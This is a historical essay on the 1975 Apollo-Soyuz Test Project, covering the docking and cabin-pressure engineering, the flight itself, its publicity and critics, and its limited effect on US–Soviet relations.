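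Engineers called Johnson's alternative "androgynous" because each craft would carry the same kind of mechanism, which could take either the active or the passive part in a docking. Each mechanism had a ring with projecting guides, shaped like fingers or petals, that fitted between the other craft's guides and lined up the two rings. Latches then caught the rings while shock absorbers took up the remaining motion, and a separate set of latches joined the spacecraft rigidly. Johnson had proposed 12 guides in 1967 and was working on a version with four when he went to Moscow. According to CosmoQuest's *This Week in Rocket History* (2021), the final design had three guides, set 120 degrees apart and facing outwards.

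The symmetrical design had an obvious appeal for two proud governments, since neither craft had to merely receive the other. Jenks, in *Androgynous Coupling and the Engineering of Peace*, writes that the engineers knew their task had political as well as technical goals. But Johnson's idea did not come from détente. NASA had considered a ring-and-cone design in 1963, when it chose a probe and drogue for Apollo, and it turned down Johnson's 1967 version because the existing equipment worked well enough. In January 1971 Low still favoured a cheaper scheme, in which an adapter in the nose of the Soyuz would accept Apollo's probe. The wish for an equal partnership probably helped the symmetrical design win over the cheaper one. Syromyatnikov's mechanism, or a descendant of it, is still in use, according to Hackaday's *The Apollo-Soyuz Legacy Lives On, Fifty Years Later* (2025).

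The two nations worked separately on their own versions of the docking system, according to NASA's *Apollo Soyuz Test Project*, a fact sheet in English and Russian. In the spring of 1972, engineers in Houston, the American contractor North American Rockwell and Soviet specialists all worked on the design at the same time. Only the parts that touched had to match, which limited how much either side had to reveal about its manufacturing. In this respect the project still resembled the parallel cooperation of the 1960s, but now neither country would have a docking if either mechanism failed to fit.

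### The cabin-pressure problem

The crews could not simply open a hatch between the two spacecraft, because the cabin atmospheres were too different. Soyuz normally carried air at 760 millimetres of mercury (mm Hg), the pressure at sea level, while Apollo carried oxygen at 258 mm Hg, about a third of that. Nitrogen from the air dissolves in the blood and tissues under pressure, and it can form bubbles if the pressure falls quickly. A cosmonaut who moved straight from Soyuz to Apollo could therefore get the bends, as divers can when they surface too fast.

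One measure of the danger is the nitrogen pressure in the air a person has been breathing, divided by the total pressure of the cabin he enters. Air is about 80 percent nitrogen, so a cosmonaut in an ordinary Soyuz breathed nitrogen at 0.8 × 760, or 608 mm Hg. Apollo's cabin pressure was 258 mm Hg, so the ratio for a move into Apollo was 608 ÷ 258, or about 2.4. He would have had to breathe pure oxygen for a long time beforehand to clear the nitrogen from his body. If he did this in Soyuz, the oxygen he released could make a fire more likely. An airlock between the craft would need a full life-support system for him to do it there.

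Apollo and Soyuz could not share an atmosphere with as much oxygen as air at sea level, because their limits did not overlap. Apollo Explorer reports that Apollo could not operate above 325 mm Hg, while Soyuz could not have more than 40 percent oxygen because of the risk of fire. At sea level the oxygen in air has a pressure of about 152 mm Hg. That would be 47 percent of the gas in a cabin at 325 mm Hg, too much for Soyuz. Keeping it to 40 percent would require a cabin pressure of at least 380 mm Hg, too much for Apollo. Both crews could have accepted a lower oxygen pressure than at sea level, but the engineers chose not to do this.

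In October 1972 the Soviets offered to lower the pressure in Soyuz while the craft were docked. Orbital Focus, a website with a log of the flight, gives the reduced pressure as 500 mm Hg. The table shows the effect of this reduction, assuming the oxygen pressure in Soyuz stayed the same as in sea-level air.

| Soyuz cabin | Total pressure (mm Hg) | Oxygen (mm Hg) | Nitrogen (mm Hg) | Nitrogen ÷ Apollo's 258 mm Hg |
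|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 760 | 152 | 608 | 2.4 |
| Lowered for docking | 500 | 152 | 348 | 1.3 |

Oxygen would then make up about 30 percent of the air, safely below the Soviet limit of 40 percent, at which the ratio would have been about 1.2. The nitrogen pressure would still have been somewhat higher than Apollo's cabin pressure, but the margin was small enough for the crews to avoid long pre-breathing. The calculation applies to someone who has had time to adjust to the lower pressure. A cosmonaut who moved to Apollo soon after the pressure fell would have had more nitrogen in his body than the table shows.

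The crews still needed an airlock, because 500 mm Hg was well above the 414 that Apollo's structure could bear. NASA built a docking module, a small chamber with Apollo's kind of docking equipment at one end and the new mechanism at the other. The rocket carried the module into orbit behind the Apollo spacecraft, which then turned round, docked with it and pulled it out of the rocket.

To transfer to Soyuz, two astronauts entered the module, closed the hatches to Apollo, and added nitrogen until the pressure rose from 255 to 490 mm Hg. Once the pressures had equalized at 510 mm Hg, they could open the hatch to Soyuz. To return, they closed the Soyuz side and let the pressure fall. Each transfer could remove nitrogen from Soyuz and raise the proportion of oxygen in its air, so the crews checked the air there every time.

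### Guidance, radio and language

The two countries flew their rendezvous differently. Soviet ground computers guided a Soyuz close to its target. Radar on both craft then locked on, and an automatic system steered the Soyuz to within 300 or 400 metres. A cosmonaut could take over for the last part, but the Soviet specialists preferred automatic control. Apollo's astronauts flew the approach themselves, and the other craft did not have to take part, so it was simpler for Apollo to do the chasing. Lunney told the press in July 1972 that Soyuz would launch first, and that Apollo's first chance to follow would be about seven and a half hours later. Apollo would then take about a day to catch up.

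The engineers also had to provide lights, reflectors and targets that the approaching crew could see, ways to measure distance and closing speed, and radios for the crews to speak to each other. That July the two sides gave communications and tracking to a fourth working group and life support to a fifth. Early in 1975, months before launch, the engineers were still dealing with the effect of Apollo's steering jets on Soyuz.

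Misunderstandings over language were a nuisance in meetings and could endanger the flight. The April 1972 agreement required each crew to learn enough of the other's language to understand and respond in normal flight and in an emergency. Aleksei Leonov, the Soviet commander, later joked that the flight had three languages, Russian, English and "Oklahomski", according to David Darling's *Apollo-Soyuz Test Project*. The third was the Russian spoken by the American commander, Thomas Stafford, who came from Oklahoma.

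The engineers worked on problems at home, agreed on an agenda by telex and telephone, and then met for a week or two. In October 1972, a NASA delegation of 27 people spent 11 days at one such meeting in Moscow. The April 1972 agreement also committed both sides to regular, direct contact between meetings, whereas Dryden had sometimes waited months for a letter.

### Equal credit and unequal work

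Almost every part of the organisation came in pairs. Lunney and his Soviet counterpart, the spacecraft designer Konstantin Bushuyev, directed the project together, and each working group had a chairman from each country. The groups met in both countries, and the negotiators signed the April 1972 agreement in two English and two Russian copies. Each control centre would direct its own spacecraft, consult the other on anything that affected both, and immediately pass on the television pictures it received. In an emergency, the commander of the host ship would decide what to do, so visitors would be under the other country's command. Each country put its own spacecraft first in the project's name.

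Publicity was harder to share equally. NASA normally released everything its control centre knew, and Low insisted on continuing to do so. The Soviets agreed to immediate disclosure if the flight went normally, but they worried that outsiders would exaggerate small faults. The two sides settled on a public information plan that would respect the "obligations and practices" of both, a phrase that left much undecided.

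The United States made the larger physical contribution. Apollo did most of the manoeuvring and carried three men to Soyuz's two. NASA also built the docking module, the most novel piece of shared equipment, and carried it into orbit. American taxpayers therefore paid for the module, which mattered later when critics complained of a one-sided bargain and of technology transfer.

The Soviets did more than these differences suggest. NASA's mission report described both spacecraft as little modified, but RussianSpaceWeb describes a variant of Soyuz, the 7K-TM, that Soviet designers produced for the flight. They also changed its life-support system and planned to have a second Soyuz ready. In December 1974 two cosmonauts rehearsed the mission in orbit on Soyuz 16. NASA used a spacecraft left over from the Moon programme and already had launchers for it.

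Lunney also had much more authority than Bushuyev. The Americans thought highly of Bushuyev, but he generally could not make decisions on his own. Blagonravov had had the same difficulty ten years before. The American lead in space had made generosity easier. Kennedy had cared above all about reaching the Moon first, but Nixon did not need to, because the Americans had already done so. Nixon told the Soviet academician Vadim Trapeznikov, in a conversation about scientific cooperation generally, "It doesn't matter who is first because we will share the results."

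### What the Soviets disclosed, and how NASA judged Soyuz

The hardest subject was the death of the Soyuz 11 crew. On 30 June 1971, just after the Soviet working groups had met the Americans in Houston, three cosmonauts died while returning from Salyut. A valve opened as the sections of their craft separated, the cabin lost its air, and they were not wearing pressure suits. According to an American intelligence bulletin summarised by the National Security Archive, Soviet crews had not worn such suits since 1969, and suits might have saved these men. The bulletin also reported that Soviet scientists were very interested in Apollo's suits and hoped to buy several.

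The deaths mattered for the joint flight because astronauts were going to enter a Soyuz whose pressure would be changing. At the October 1972 talks on cabin air, the Soviets said they would develop an emergency system for restoring pressure, as NASA had suggested. The Americans learned only then, after two years of talks, that earlier Soyuz craft had carried no such system, or any pressurised gas at all. Those craft got their oxygen from a chemical, potassium superoxide.

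Bushuyev explained the Soyuz 11 failure to NASA at a review in Moscow in October 1973, more than two years after the accident. During the same visit Leonov described the changes to Soyuz, his crewmate Valery Kubasov described the spacesuits, and Feoktistov showed Low a mock-up of Salyut. The Americans also learned about the Soviet flight control centre at Kaliningrad, near Moscow. In April 1975 the American crew saw the launch site at Baikonur, in Kazakhstan, which the Soviet Union had long kept closed to Americans. Kennedy's negotiators could not have expected such access, but it came after the Soviets had already committed themselves to the flight.

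NASA could test the docking equipment, and the two sides jointly tested how the systems worked together. But NASA had no such way to check the rest of Soyuz, and depended largely on Soviet explanations and on how earlier flights had gone. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a group of outside experts that advises NASA, raised questions about the project, and Lunney put them to Bushuyev in early 1975. On 5 April a Soyuz rocket failed on its way to orbit and its two cosmonauts made an emergency landing, a failure Bushuyev also explained.

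The two sides decided to go ahead at a flight readiness review in Moscow in May 1975, where each working group reported on its own systems. Low concentrated on what the crews would do in an emergency. The planners had allowed for an astronaut or cosmonaut to return in the other country's spacecraft, but had provided no extra equipment for it. After the review, James Fletcher, head of NASA since 1971, told President Gerald Ford that the flight was ready. NASA held its own final review at the Kennedy Space Center in June.

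## The July 1975 flight, its public staging and its critics

Soyuz 19 left Baikonur on 15 July 1975 with Aleksei Leonov and Valery Kubasov on board. According to NASA, this was the first Soviet launch broadcast to a worldwide television audience. Apollo followed from Florida seven and a half hours later, carrying Thomas Stafford, Vance Brand and Donald "Deke" Slayton. Another Soviet crew was already on the Salyut 4 space station. Time's *Appointment in Space* interpreted this as one-upmanship, because the Soviets would have two crews in space to the Americans' one.

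### Two days in orbit together

Apollo took two days to catch up with Soyuz. According to Apollo Explorer, Brand sighted Soyuz as a speck in his sextant at 8 a.m. Houston time on 17 July. A few minutes later Slayton radioed Soyuz in Russian, and Kubasov answered in English. The two craft docked over the Atlantic at 11:10, and Leonov said, "Soyuz and Apollo are shaking hands now."

The crews had to wait another three hours to meet. When Slayton opened the hatch into the docking module, he smelled burned glue, and Brand put on an oxygen mask while controllers looked for the cause. The controllers found no danger and the smell faded, so Stafford and Slayton went in and raised the pressure. At 2:17 p.m., over Metz, France, Stafford opened the last hatch and shook Leonov's hand.

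The crews made four transfers that day and the next. According to RussianSpaceWeb, one cosmonaut always stayed in Soyuz and one astronaut in Apollo, because there would have been no time to use the airlock if the ships had to separate in a hurry. Stafford spent 7 hours 10 minutes aboard Soyuz, Brand 6 hours 30 minutes and Slayton 1 hour 35 minutes. Leonov spent 5 hours 43 minutes on the American side and Kubasov 4 hours 57 minutes.

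On the first night the Soviet instruments detected a possible leak between the closed hatches. Controllers in Houston and Moscow worked on it while the crews slept, and concluded that the trapped gas had only warmed and expanded. Apollo Explorer quotes Neil Hutchinson, an American flight director, who had never met his Soviet counterpart but found his answers prompt and professional. Hutchinson thought he could run another joint flight "with a heck of a lot less fuss", and regretted that none was planned, comparing it to going to the Moon once and never going back.

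The crews closed the hatches for the last time at 4 p.m. on 18 July and undocked the next morning, after about 44 hours docked. Apollo then moved between Soyuz and the Sun, creating an artificial eclipse so the cosmonauts could photograph the Sun's outer atmosphere. Slayton flew Apollo back for a second docking, in which the Soviet mechanism took the active part. He lost sight of the target against the bright Earth, and after contact he accidentally fired Apollo's steering jets for about three seconds. The joined ships swayed, and Vladimir Syromyatnikov, the Soviet docking specialist, feared the strain had damaged his mechanism. Apollo Explorer reports that the loads were within the safety limits, and Syromyatnikov conceded that the mechanism had worked well "under unfavorable conditions."

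The ships undocked for the last time at 10:27, after about 47 hours joined in all. Slayton then flew Apollo around Soyuz at distances of 150, 500 and 1,000 metres, shining light at reflectors on the side of the Soviet ship. Scientists could use the reflected light to work out how much atomic oxygen and nitrogen there was at that height. The closest pass failed because stray light misaligned the instrument, but the other two produced usable data.

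### The landings

Soyuz landed in Kazakhstan on 21 July, just before 6 a.m. Houston time. Soviet television showed it live, which was rare, and crowds watched in homes and shops across the country. Apollo Explorer records that the cloud of dust from the landing rockets briefly alarmed viewers who did not know what it was. Three minutes later Kubasov climbed out, looking a little shaky.

Apollo stayed up three days longer for its own experiments, and its return on 24 July nearly killed the crew. At about 9,100 metres the astronauts should have armed two switches for the automatic landing system, but the cabin was noisy and nobody did. Brand noticed that the parachutes had not come out and released the first set by hand. The craft began to sway, and its steering jets fired to steady it. A valve that had opened to let in fresh air also drew in fumes from the jets. NASA's *Apollo Soyuz Mission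 Anomaly Report No. 1* (1975) found that toxic gas entered the cabin for 30 seconds, until the crew disabled the jets at 2,925 metres.

The capsule hit the sea and turned over, leaving the men hanging upside down in their straps. Stafford freed himself, fetched the oxygen masks and saw that Brand was unconscious. He held a mask over Brand's face until Brand came round. The astronauts mentioned the gas only when they felt unwell during the welcoming ceremony on the recovery ship, and they spent two weeks in hospital in Honolulu. Doctors there found a small tumour on Slayton's lung that proved benign.

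### How each government presented the flight

President Gerald Ford had been using the cosmonauts to promote détente since shortly after Richard Nixon's resignation. In September 1974 he took Leonov, Kubasov and Vladimir Shatalov to a police picnic in Alexandria, Virginia, to show them "a bit of Americana." Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told him that the cosmonauts' visit would also reassure Moscow that American policy had not changed. Ellis contrasts their reception with that of Gherman Titov, whose 1962 American tour began with cheering teenagers and ended with newspapers calling him a mouthpiece for the Communist Party.

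NASA wanted Ford to have a much more visible role in the flight. Its officials proposed that he hold a joint press conference with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, or even meet the cosmonauts when they landed. Ford's press secretary thought that greeting the astronauts on the recovery ship, as Nixon had done after Apollo 11, "smacks too much of Nixon." Ford instead watched the Soyuz launch on television with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and telephoned the crews after the handshake.

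The call lasted nine minutes instead of the planned five. A NASA official had drafted questions for each crewman, expecting Ford to choose a few, but Ford asked them all. The five men shared three headsets and had to keep passing them round. Ford asked Slayton, as "the world's oldest space rookie", whether he had any advice for young people, and asked Stafford whether the docking system would suit future international flights.

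Before the handshake, a well-known television announcer, Viktor Balashov, read the crews a message from Brezhnev. In it, Brezhnev said that détente had "made possible the first international spaceflight" and that the joined craft were a forerunner of international space stations. At a press conference in orbit the next day, Leonov also credited the "climate of detente" for the mission. For Soviet speakers, the flight confirmed that détente was already working. Stafford said that when he opened the hatch he had thought of "a new era in the history of man." Ford, who had to defend détente at home, also presented the flight as a beginning. In a message before launch, summarised by the National Security Archive, he said it had already shown that the two countries could cooperate on an important undertaking.

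The ceremonies, like the engineering, were carefully balanced between the two countries. Stafford handed over five American flags and received Soviet ones. The crews joined two halves of a medallion, exchanged tree seeds and signed certificates for the official record books. Soyuz carried up a United Nations flag, which Apollo brought back to Earth. Apollo Explorer also lists papers by the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky and his American counterpart Robert Goddard among the items flown. But each side also used its airtime to promote itself. As the ships passed over the Soviet Union, Kubasov told American viewers in English that his country covered a sixth of the Earth's land and that the Soviet Army had defeated the Germans at Stalingrad. Brand later pointed out Massachusetts, where Goddard had launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket.

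After the astronauts recovered, all five men toured both countries. Apollo Explorer reports that the public received them warmly wherever they went. In Chicago, schoolchildren waved signs in Russian, and in Nashville the crews attended the Grand Ole Opry, a country music show. Brezhnev wrote to Ford that they had been "messengers of good will."

The Soviet Union probably gained more standing than the United States, because it had lost the race to the Moon and had more to gain. President Ford's message put Soviet achievements beside American ones, pairing Yuri Gagarin with John Glenn. According to Ellis, it also credited the Soviet rover Lunokhod, along with Apollo, with bringing back lunar samples, although the Soviet samples had come back on other probes, such as Luna 16. Moscow also showed that it could launch and land a crew on live television without embarrassment. The Americans had already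 landed on the Moon, so a shared docking could add little to their rank. They gained some credit for generosity, and Ford gained an argument for working with Moscow. At the end of July he went to Helsinki to sign the Final Act, an agreement on European security that many Americans thought too favourable to the Soviet Union. If astronauts could work together in orbit, he told reporters, "we as statesmen have an obligation to do as well on Earth."

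### What the public made of it

Before the flight, NASA expected about 3,000 journalists at the launch site and more coverage than for any mission except Apollo 11. EARTH Magazine's *Apollo-Soyuz mission launches space collaboration* reports that millions of people around the world watched the docking. Audience size does not measure approval, and both Ellis and NASA's history base their accounts of the public reaction on newspapers rather than opinion polls.

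Those newspapers suggest that Soviet viewers were more excited than Americans. The Baltimore Sun reported that shoppers filled Moscow's stores to watch the launches, and the Christian Science Monitor described millions of people watching "awestruck". In the United States, the Chicago Tribune ran the headline "Its Just Another (yawn) Space Flight", and the Philadelphia Inquirer complained that platitudes were dull in space too. Novelty partly explains the contrast, since Americans had been watching live spaceflight for years and Soviet viewers had not. Soviet citizens who thought the flight a waste of money also had no free press in which to complain. Still, the crowds that American correspondents saw in Moscow are some evidence of real interest. On 18 July, controllers in Houston read the Apollo crew a news item about another popular event in the Soviet Union, an exhibition called "Technology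 in the American Home", similar to the one where Nixon and Nikita Khrushchev had argued in 1959.

The Americans who turned out for the tours were friendly, but people hostile to the cosmonauts were unlikely to attend. Commentators were harsher. Some objected to détente in general, while others, including several who supported space exploration, objected to the flight in particular.

### The price of a show

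NASA's managers had set a ceiling of $250 million for the whole project, and in October 1973 the agency gave congressmen the same figure for its total cost. This was about a twentieth of the annual budget Congress gave NASA in the autumn of Kennedy's Moon offer, and less after inflation. Critics objected less to the size of the cost than to how little the flight achieved for the money. Jonathan Spivak of the Wall Street Journal called it a "costly space circus" in which propaganda left little time for science. A cartoon in the Los Angeles Times showed the two craft joined by a briefcase marked "Madison Avenue", the New York street associated with advertising.

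The most awkward evidence for this charge comes from inside NASA. George Low, who had negotiated the project in Moscow, asked for a briefing on the crews' plans in September 1974, ten months before launch. He wrote that he had just spoken to the crews and realised "I know very little about what we will do jointly in space while docked." Olin Teague, the Texas congressman who had resented Kennedy's offer, now chaired the House committee that oversaw NASA. He called the project "strictly a political, psychological effort." In 1973 he insisted that Apollo carry enough experiments to be worth flying even if the Soviets withdrew.

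Partly because of such pressure, the mission carried 28 science experiments. NASA could also point to the docking system, which it had tested in both directions. While Stafford was in orbit, a journalist in Moscow asked him why anyone should spend money on space when there were so many problems on Earth. He replied that the long-term benefits would repay it.

His answer defended spaceflight in general but did not explain why this flight needed the Soviets. The eclipse and the measurements of oxygen and nitrogen required two spacecraft, though both could have been American. The critics were largely right about the science, but Alton Frye's view that a joint Moon flight made sense only as politics applies equally well here. NASA also benefited from the politics, because its astronauts got one more mission before a gap that lasted until the first Space Shuttle flight in 1981.

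### Senator Proxmire and the safety of Soyuz

William Proxmire, a Wisconsin Democrat who chaired a Senate appropriations subcommittee, led the criticism of the flight's safety. He had at first liked cooperation because it might save money. He changed his mind after Soyuz 15 failed to dock with a space station in August 1974 and came home after two days. He asked NASA for a complete safety review and described the Soviet record as "dismal". One cosmonaut had died in 1967 and three in 1971, and Soyuz 10 had also had trouble docking. Proxmire argued that no "intangible benefits of 'detente'" could justify the risk to American lives.

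The launch failure of 5 April 1975 strengthened Proxmire's case. NASA (1975) told Ford three days later that all seventeen previous Soyuz missions had reached orbit. On 9 April Proxmire told the Senate that the programme had a failure rate of 28 percent, which matches the five of eighteen flights he had complained about. He asked the CIA for an assessment. A CIA record shows that he opened one briefing with his concern for the astronauts and raised the question of preparing the testimony for publication. In June Carl Duckett, the agency's deputy director for science and technology, told the subcommittee that he did not think the Soviets were "in good shape to handle two missions at once." According to Apollo Explorer, Proxmire released this testimony on 2 July, and he urged NASA to wait until the Salyut crew had landed.

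NASA refused. According to its account of the preparations, officials said they had full confidence in the Soviet controllers, who planned to run Salyut from an old control centre in Crimea and the joint flight from the new one near Moscow. The agency also told Proxmire that the rocket for the joint flight was from an updated group that had flown ten times.

Stafford dismissed Proxmire as an opportunist who had never shown much concern for astronauts before. This may be fair, since Proxmire was a persistent critic of NASA's spending, but it does not show that his figures were wrong. The success of Soyuz 19 does not show that either, because even if 28 percent of Soyuz flights failed, about seven in ten would still succeed.

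His argument is weak because the 28 percent was not the risk to the Americans. A failed launch or docking would have cancelled the visit without hurting anyone on Apollo. Both fatal accidents happened while cosmonauts were returning to Earth, and the astronauts would have returned in Soyuz only if an emergency had trapped them there. They did face some danger during their hours aboard Soyuz. The one accident that threatened their lives came from Apollo's own jets and a checklist its crew had not followed.

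### Technology transfer

American officials had worried about technology transfer from the start. In 1971 the embassy in Moscow reported that the Soviets needed American technology to get their space station working before Skylab flew, and would accept the political drawbacks of "supping with the devil" to obtain it. After the Soyuz 11 crew died, the CIA judged that Soviet engineers had reached the limits of their existing hardware, and that this was a main reason for Soviet interest in exchanges.

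Ellis considers the fears well founded, because Soviet intelligence services were then putting considerable resources into obtaining American technical secrets. Stafford, one of the flight's strongest supporters, told the White House in October 1974 that the United States was seven to ten years ahead in many areas, particularly computers, and that the problem was complicated. When the staff of Teague's committee asked a CIA officer what the Americans would gain technologically, he answered little or nothing. If both men were right, any leak would have been a loss with little or no gain in return. Some members of the public also objected. A man from New Jersey wrote to his senator that the Russians already had "our wheat", a reference to grain sales in 1972 that had raised prices in the United States, and asked why they should have space technology too.

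Low had told the Senate in 1971 that two drivers who want to arrive at the same place at the same time must agree on the road and the speed, but need not discuss their engines. NASA later gave another worried senator much the same answer. It was a good answer about hardware, but it dealt less fully with what visiting engineers might learn from watching how NASA planned, tested and managed a flight. NASA was already much more open than the Soviet programme, however, so the Americans probably learned more about such methods from the visits than they gave away.

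The critics had good reason to be suspicious, but later evidence has not shown that Soviet intelligence used the joint flight to get what it wanted. Walter Cunningham, who had flown on Apollo 7, wrote in 1977 that when it came to who had gained what, "we were had!" He was well informed, but this was his opinion and not evidence of a theft. Ellis discusses the accusation at length but names no secret that the Soviets obtained through the flight. Successful spying may never become public, so a loss remains possible.

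### Parity with a weaker and repressive partner

The columnist Joseph Kraft described the flight in the Washington Post as an empty spectacle that falsely made Soviet science and technology look as good as America's. Loren Graham, a historian of Soviet science, wrote in the New York Times that secrecy and bureaucracy usually stifled scientific exchanges between the two countries. The handshake alone did not show viewers these obstacles.

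The flight's defenders had designed it to display equal skill, so they could hardly deny that it flattered the Soviet programme. Their best answer was that the flattery did little harm. Everyone knew that the Americans had landed on the Moon, and specialists could see that Apollo had done most of the flying. Ford also needed Moscow's agreement on more important matters, and believed that "the process of negotiation must be sustained." But this answer holds only if the recognition stopped at spaceflight, and other critics feared that it would extend to the Soviet system as a whole.

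These critics drew attention to the people the Soviet government persecuted. On the day of the launches Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat and a leading opponent of détente, attended a rally at Cape Kennedy for Soviet Jews, where protesters called for cooperation on Earth to match cooperation in space. In New York the Jewish Defence League burned a model rocket outside the Soviet mission to the United Nations. Several newspapers and a congressman compared the cosmonauts with Alexandr Solzhenitsyn, the exiled novelist who had written about Soviet labour camps. Solzhenitsyn was in Washington on 17 July, and the New York Times pointed out that Ford avoided meeting him that day but telephoned the crews.

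The Times's own editorial had been more forgiving. It called Solzhenitsyn and the joint flight "unrepresentative extremes", and warned only against letting détente become one-sided goodwill. In Helsinki on 30 July, Brezhnev said he was a bit surprised that some Americans had opposed the project because they thought Soviet technology was weaker. "In the United States," he added, "everything is criticised."

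## US–Soviet relations after the flight, and whether it changed them

Brezhnev told the crews that détente had made their flight possible, and Ford hoped the flight would make détente easier to defend. The two views are compatible, but the record of the next sixteen years supports Brezhnev's much better than Ford's.

### Détente came first

The two governments began talks on limiting long-range missiles in 1969, a year before their engineers met in Moscow to discuss docking. At the May 1972 summit, Nixon and the Soviet leaders signed the space agreement and SALT I two days apart, more than three years before the flight. Whelan's *Soviet Attitude Toward International Cooperation in Space*, a 1982 study for the US Senate, concluded that détente made the flight possible and that the flight then gave détente "another push forward." The dates support the first claim, but the second needs evidence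 that relations were better after July 1975 than they would have been without the flight.

Clayton Swope, a space-policy analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, argues in *Fifty Years Later, Lessons from Apollo-Soyuz for Today* that the mission was not a product of détente, because officials and scientists had been laying its foundations since the late 1950s. In his 1977 foreword to NASA's history of the project, Christopher Kraft, who directed NASA's Houston centre, similarly called it the product of nearly twenty years' evolution. But those foundations existed throughout the 1960s without leading to a joint flight. The earlier work helps to explain why engineers had procedures to build on in 1970, but not why both governments were suddenly willing to pay for a flight.

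### From Helsinki to Afghanistan

Ford signed the Helsinki Final Act on 1 August 1975, eight days after the Apollo crew splashed down. By the end of the year the two countries were backing opposite sides in a civil war in Angola, which had just become independent of Portugal. Moscow sent arms and Cuba sent troops to one side, while Washington secretly armed the other until Congress cut off the money. Ford had presented the flight as an argument for détente, but in March 1976, less than eight months after it, he announced that he had stopped using the word. Ronald Reagan was challenging him for the Republican nomination at the time.

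Relations were worse by the end of the decade. *History of U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space* lists disputes over Soviet treatment of dissidents, American recognition of China in January 1979, a report of a Soviet brigade in Cuba, and NATO's decision that December to put new American missiles in Europe. Whelan calls the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, which began the same month, a "watershed event."

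Jimmy Carter signed the second missile treaty, SALT II, in June 1979, but the brigade report turned senators against it, and he shelved it after the invasion. Whelan describes these difficulties in some detail in a study of space cooperation, and nobody in his account defends the treaty by pointing to the flight. This is weak evidence that leaders did not cite the flight, since he was not writing a history of the Senate debate. He also records that both countries promised to respect the limits in SALT I and SALT II anyway. The limits served both countries, which kept to them even without a ratified treaty while giving up their joint plans in space.

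Military spending does not support Ford's case much either. American spending had been shrinking as a share of the economy since the late 1960s, and it began to rise again at the end of the 1970s. The Soviet budget was secret, but in 1983 the CIA estimated that Soviet military spending had grown by about 2 percent a year since 1976, roughly half its earlier rate. The Soviet economy was also slowing in those years, which is a much more likely explanation than the flight.

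### What event data show

Some political scientists have tried to measure the relationship directly, using event data. Coders read news reports, classify each act by one state towards another, and score it as conflictual or cooperative. The political scientist Edward Azar built a widely used data set, the Conflict and Peace Data Bank (COPDAB), from The New York Times and various regional newspapers.

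Parus Analytics, a consultancy that works with event data, charts the COPDAB scores for American actions towards the Soviet Union from 1948 to 1978. The scores were always negative until 1962 and roughly neutral for the rest of the 1960s. They became positive in 1971, peaked around the time of Nixon's resignation in August 1974, and fell throughout Ford's presidency. By 1976 they had returned to their level after the Cuban missile crisis.

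The flight therefore took place about halfway through the decline. The docking, the telephone call and the crews' tours were themselves cooperative acts, so they should have raised the scores for a while even if the flight had no wider effect. Any rise was too small or too brief to stop the decline. The scores cannot rule out that relations would have worsened faster without the flight. They also cover only US actions, and only those that newspapers chose to report.

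Event data are more informative about the large improvement that came later. Schneider, Widmer and Ruloff, in *Personality, Unilateralism, or Bullying*, extended COPDAB to the end of 1989 and looked for the cause of the improvement. They used an interrupted time series, which tests whether scores after a dated event differ from what earlier scores would predict. They tested three explanations: Mikhail Gorbachev's arrival as Soviet leader in March 1985, the one-sided Soviet arms-control gestures that followed, and American pressure in Reagan's first term. Gorbachev's arrival had the strongest support. The gestures seem to have had some effect, but hostile acts offset it, and American pressure mattered less. Ward and Rajmaira (1992), in *Reciprocity and Norms in U.S.-Soviet Foreign Policy*, also found a marked shift after Gorbachev came to power.

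Neither study tested joint projects. Schneider and his co-authors cite earlier work by Michael McGinnis and John Williams, who found that the relationship between 1948 and 1978 was very robust to unforeseen events and to one side's changes of policy. If so, two days of visits in orbit were unlikely to change it. Schneider and his co-authors also remark that scholars had not convincingly shown whether cooperation in a single field can spread to the relationship as a whole, as the flight's supporters had hoped. The method has an obvious weakness, because other things besides the Soviet leader changed in 1985. Even so, the greatest improvement in relations during the Cold War began almost ten years after the only joint flight, when the two countries had no space agreement.

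### The sequel that never flew

A single flight may be too small a test of whether cooperation in space could change relations. NASA's leaders had expected the 1975 mission to be the first of several, and a continuing programme might have had more influence, but it was hard to arrange. Clay Morgan, who wrote a chronology for the agency, reports in *Competition, Cooperation, and Compromise* that NASA made proposals for future docking systems in October 1973. The Soviets promised an answer by June 1974, then by September, and then put it off indefinitely.

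American officials had doubts as well. In May 1974 Brent Scowcroft, the deputy national security adviser, prepared Kissinger for a meeting with Gromyko in a briefing that the National Security Archive has published. He reported that the Soviets had ruled out a mission to a Salyut station, and that NASA doubted the value of repeating a flight with only an Apollo and a Soyuz. He suspected that Keldysh's serious illness was slowing the Soviet side.

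George Low tried again in March 1975. He told Keldysh that the two sides had to agree by January 1976 on matters such as cabin pressure and docking tunnel width if the Space Shuttle, NASA's planned reusable spacecraft, was to be able to dock with Soviet craft on its first missions. The Soviets agreed in May to talk after the flight. The Americans then postponed a planning meeting due that autumn. By August 1976 the Shuttle's managers preferred to move people between spacecraft in spacesuits, and Glynn Lunney warned Kraft that if the Soviets wanted the Shuttle to service their stations, "we need to understand what's in it for us." NASA later cancelled the Shuttle's docking system.

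The old habits also persisted outside the docking teams. In October 1975 two Soviet craft landed on Venus, where NASA was planning to send a mission in 1978. *Soviet Space Cooperation on Lunar Planetary Activities* describes how Noel Hinners, NASA's head of space science, wrote in November, four months after the handshake, to ask for a briefing by the end of the year in case the Americans needed to change their design. He received no formal answer and was left waiting, much as Hugh Dryden had been. The Soviets published some findings over the following months and promised a fuller account later.

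The most serious plan was to dock the Shuttle with a Salyut. It had a better scientific rationale than the 1975 flight, because a Salyut could stay in orbit for years and the Shuttle could carry people and heavy supplies to it. The two sides reached an understanding in Washington in October 1976, but NASA would not sign anything just before a presidential election. In May 1977 the Carter administration renewed the space agreement for five years, and NASA and the Soviet Academy agreed to study a first Shuttle–Salyut flight in 1981. One working group would choose experiments, another would plan operations, and a third would consider an international space platform.

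NASA had taken notice of the critics of 1975. Hinners told Congress in February 1978 that he wanted a roughly equal split of resources, and that the joint experiments would have to compete with NASA's other science on merit. At talks in Moscow in November 1977, the Soviets offered 11 experiment proposals. In December they supplied technical data on their new station, Salyut 6, which had two docking ports. They had said they withdrew Salyut from the earlier project because it lacked a second port.

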